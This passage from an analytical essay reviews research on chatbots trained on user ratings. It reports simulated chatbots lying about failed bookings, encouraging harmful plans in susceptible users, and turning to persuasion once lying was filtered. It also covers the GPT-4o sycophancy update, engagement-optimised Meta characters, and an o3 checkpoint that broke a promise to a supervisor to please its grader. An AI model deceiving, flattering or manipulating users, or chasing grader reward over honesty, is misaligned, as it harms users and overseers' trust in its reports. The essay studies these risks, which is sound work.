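In the third setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of wanting the trip it had failed to book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

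The fourth setting comes closest to the recommender case. An undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It had influenced the users who rated it in a way that raised its later reward, although Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

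In further training on the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

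The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, because blocking deception had made persuasion more useful.

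No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined which replies the simulated users rewarded. They therefore built in the weakness that training exploited, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did with the polarisation rule in their simulation. The conversations also covered only one or two chatbot replies, so the chatbot could not have earned extra reward by changing someone's preferences lastingly. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiment is good evidence that training on user ratings can teach flattery, deception and brief persuasion, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to shift its users' preferences over months.

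### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

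The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

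User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users had tried it before the launch, and their responses looked favourable. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the positive results. This works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, except that both training and selection favoured immediate approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

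OpenAI's update is strong evidence that a deployed chatbot can become worse while its users give it good ratings. But training a chatbot only to maximize its next rating could encourage flattery even if changing users brought no benefit. OpenAI's detailed account also doesn't report whether users' beliefs or decisions changed during those few days.

### Chatbots built for engagement

ChatGPT's developers wanted a useful assistant, whereas Meta has optimised chatbots directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and tested each of those eight on users for a week.

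Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them, among those who used them at all. On large feeds, a gain of about 0.1% counts as a success. The measures differ, and a new product has more room to improve, but gains this large suggest that changing a chatbot's behaviour can affect engagement much more than another adjustment to a mature feed can.

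Nonetheless, the training was short-sighted because it scored one reply at a time, given the conversation so far. Its main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. The team also experimented with users' reactions, including whether someone sent another message within ten minutes, but decided that models of these reactions were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups could reward flattery. The team used some of these predictions, but only to help select training examples.

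A chatbot can also exploit an imperfect reward without increasing real use. On conversations sampled from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but use fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and became more cautious with later versions.

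Training scored only single replies, but a week-long test could still select a chatbot that made people more attached to it. Nie and colleagues report engagement, tone, refusals and how well the characters followed instructions, but not whether users became lonelier, happier or less interested in talking to other people.

### Do chatbot users change?

One experiment comes closer to measuring changes in users' preferences than most studies of feeds do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who said they would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both).

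The researchers randomly assigned topics, which helps to show what caused the change. The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. The shift therefore depended on what people talked about, and using a chatbot every day was not enough to produce it.

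This kind of change would benefit a company that trained its chatbot for engagement, since people who prefer to confide in a chatbot will presumably use it more. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, although the researchers did not randomise how validating it was. The study measured stated preferences, and participants may simply have learned that AI was better at such conversations than they expected. It also tested how using a chatbot affected people, but not whether training had taught the chatbot to produce that effect.

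Engagement can grow even when people don't enjoy a chatbot more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users. In trials with 3,534 people, after four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, people's desire to continue ("wanting") no longer matched how much they enjoyed the conversations ("liking"). There was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so a company that tuned this trait for attachment might not end up with an obviously clingy chatbot.

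Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But users chose the service themselves, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to chatbots for company. Nearly two-thirds also did not complete the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for dropouts.

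There is also some evidence that users reward conversations they may later regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do this. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

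Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said that the words weren't really theirs. A thumbs-up given before the message was sent could not reflect that regret. Asking for the rating later would help in such cases, but it would also reward the chatbot for influencing how people feel afterwards, as with the final-reward objective. Sharma and colleagues caution that the high ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement.

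### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves just like one that follows its developers.

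Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by making their preferences conflict. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was probably following the grader.

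Researchers tested four versions saved during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was clear in some tests and weak or mixed in others. The way the model resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

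Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
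| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. It deceived the supervisor, but the experiment is evidence about pleasing a grader, because the difference between the rows comes from the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward and what leadership wanted. The grader in the documents was a program with fixed preferences, which the model had no opportunity to change. Even a strong reward-seeker might never try to change its grader's preferences if it can earn full reward by satisfying them.

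### How far does the precedent go?

Companies have for years retrained recommenders on feedback from people the recommenders influence, but have published little about how those people's tastes changed. Meta's account of its AI characters also omits this information. The public record for general chatbots is somewhat better, since OpenAI collaborated on the month-long experiment and Anthropic researchers published the analysis of Claude, but outsiders still depend on companies for data.

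The recommender case shows that a feedback loop can operate at scale with little public measurement of its effects on users. Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender learned to change the people who give it feedback in order to increase its reward, so any argument that more capable systems will do this has to rest on how they differ from recommenders.

A recommender must discover from clicks which sequences of items change people, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about persuasion from human writing. Feedback may only need to make it use that knowledge more often. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a small model with safety training learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. A more capable model should be better at recognising who is easily influenced and choosing what to say to them. Better training over long horizons would also let it benefit from changes in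 users that take weeks to increase its reward. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. If the grader is a person, a model that closely tracks what earns approval might also learn that what the person approves of can change.

On the other hand, much of the training that makes models more capable uses automatic graders, which have no preferences to shift. A model might tamper with the tests, which would corrupt its scores without changing anyone's preferences. Paid annotators do have preferences, but the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it has little opportunity to change one annotator's preferences and get higher ratings from that person later.

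Changing what people want is also usually harder than flattering them. Freitas-Groff made a similar point about recommenders. This difference may become less reassuring as companies get better at detecting flattery and lies. When the filter in the booking experiment made lying less rewarding, the chatbot turned to persuasion instead, and a stronger model might do the same over a longer period.

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. The update had changed the chatbot's replies suddenly, so people could see the problem by reading them. If a chatbot gradually made its users more dependent on it, the problem might be harder to notice, because each reply might look reasonable and the ratings might keep improving.

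The incentive to shift users' preferences would be strongest for an assistant that remembers each user, is trained often on the same users' reactions, and is rewarded for how much they use or approve of it months later. OpenAI's update used memory and user ratings, and Meta selected its chatbots for engagement, but neither company describes training a chatbot to maximise reward over months. Recommender engineers have already developed some of the methods such training would need, including Pinterest's labels for whether people return to a saved Pin within a week.
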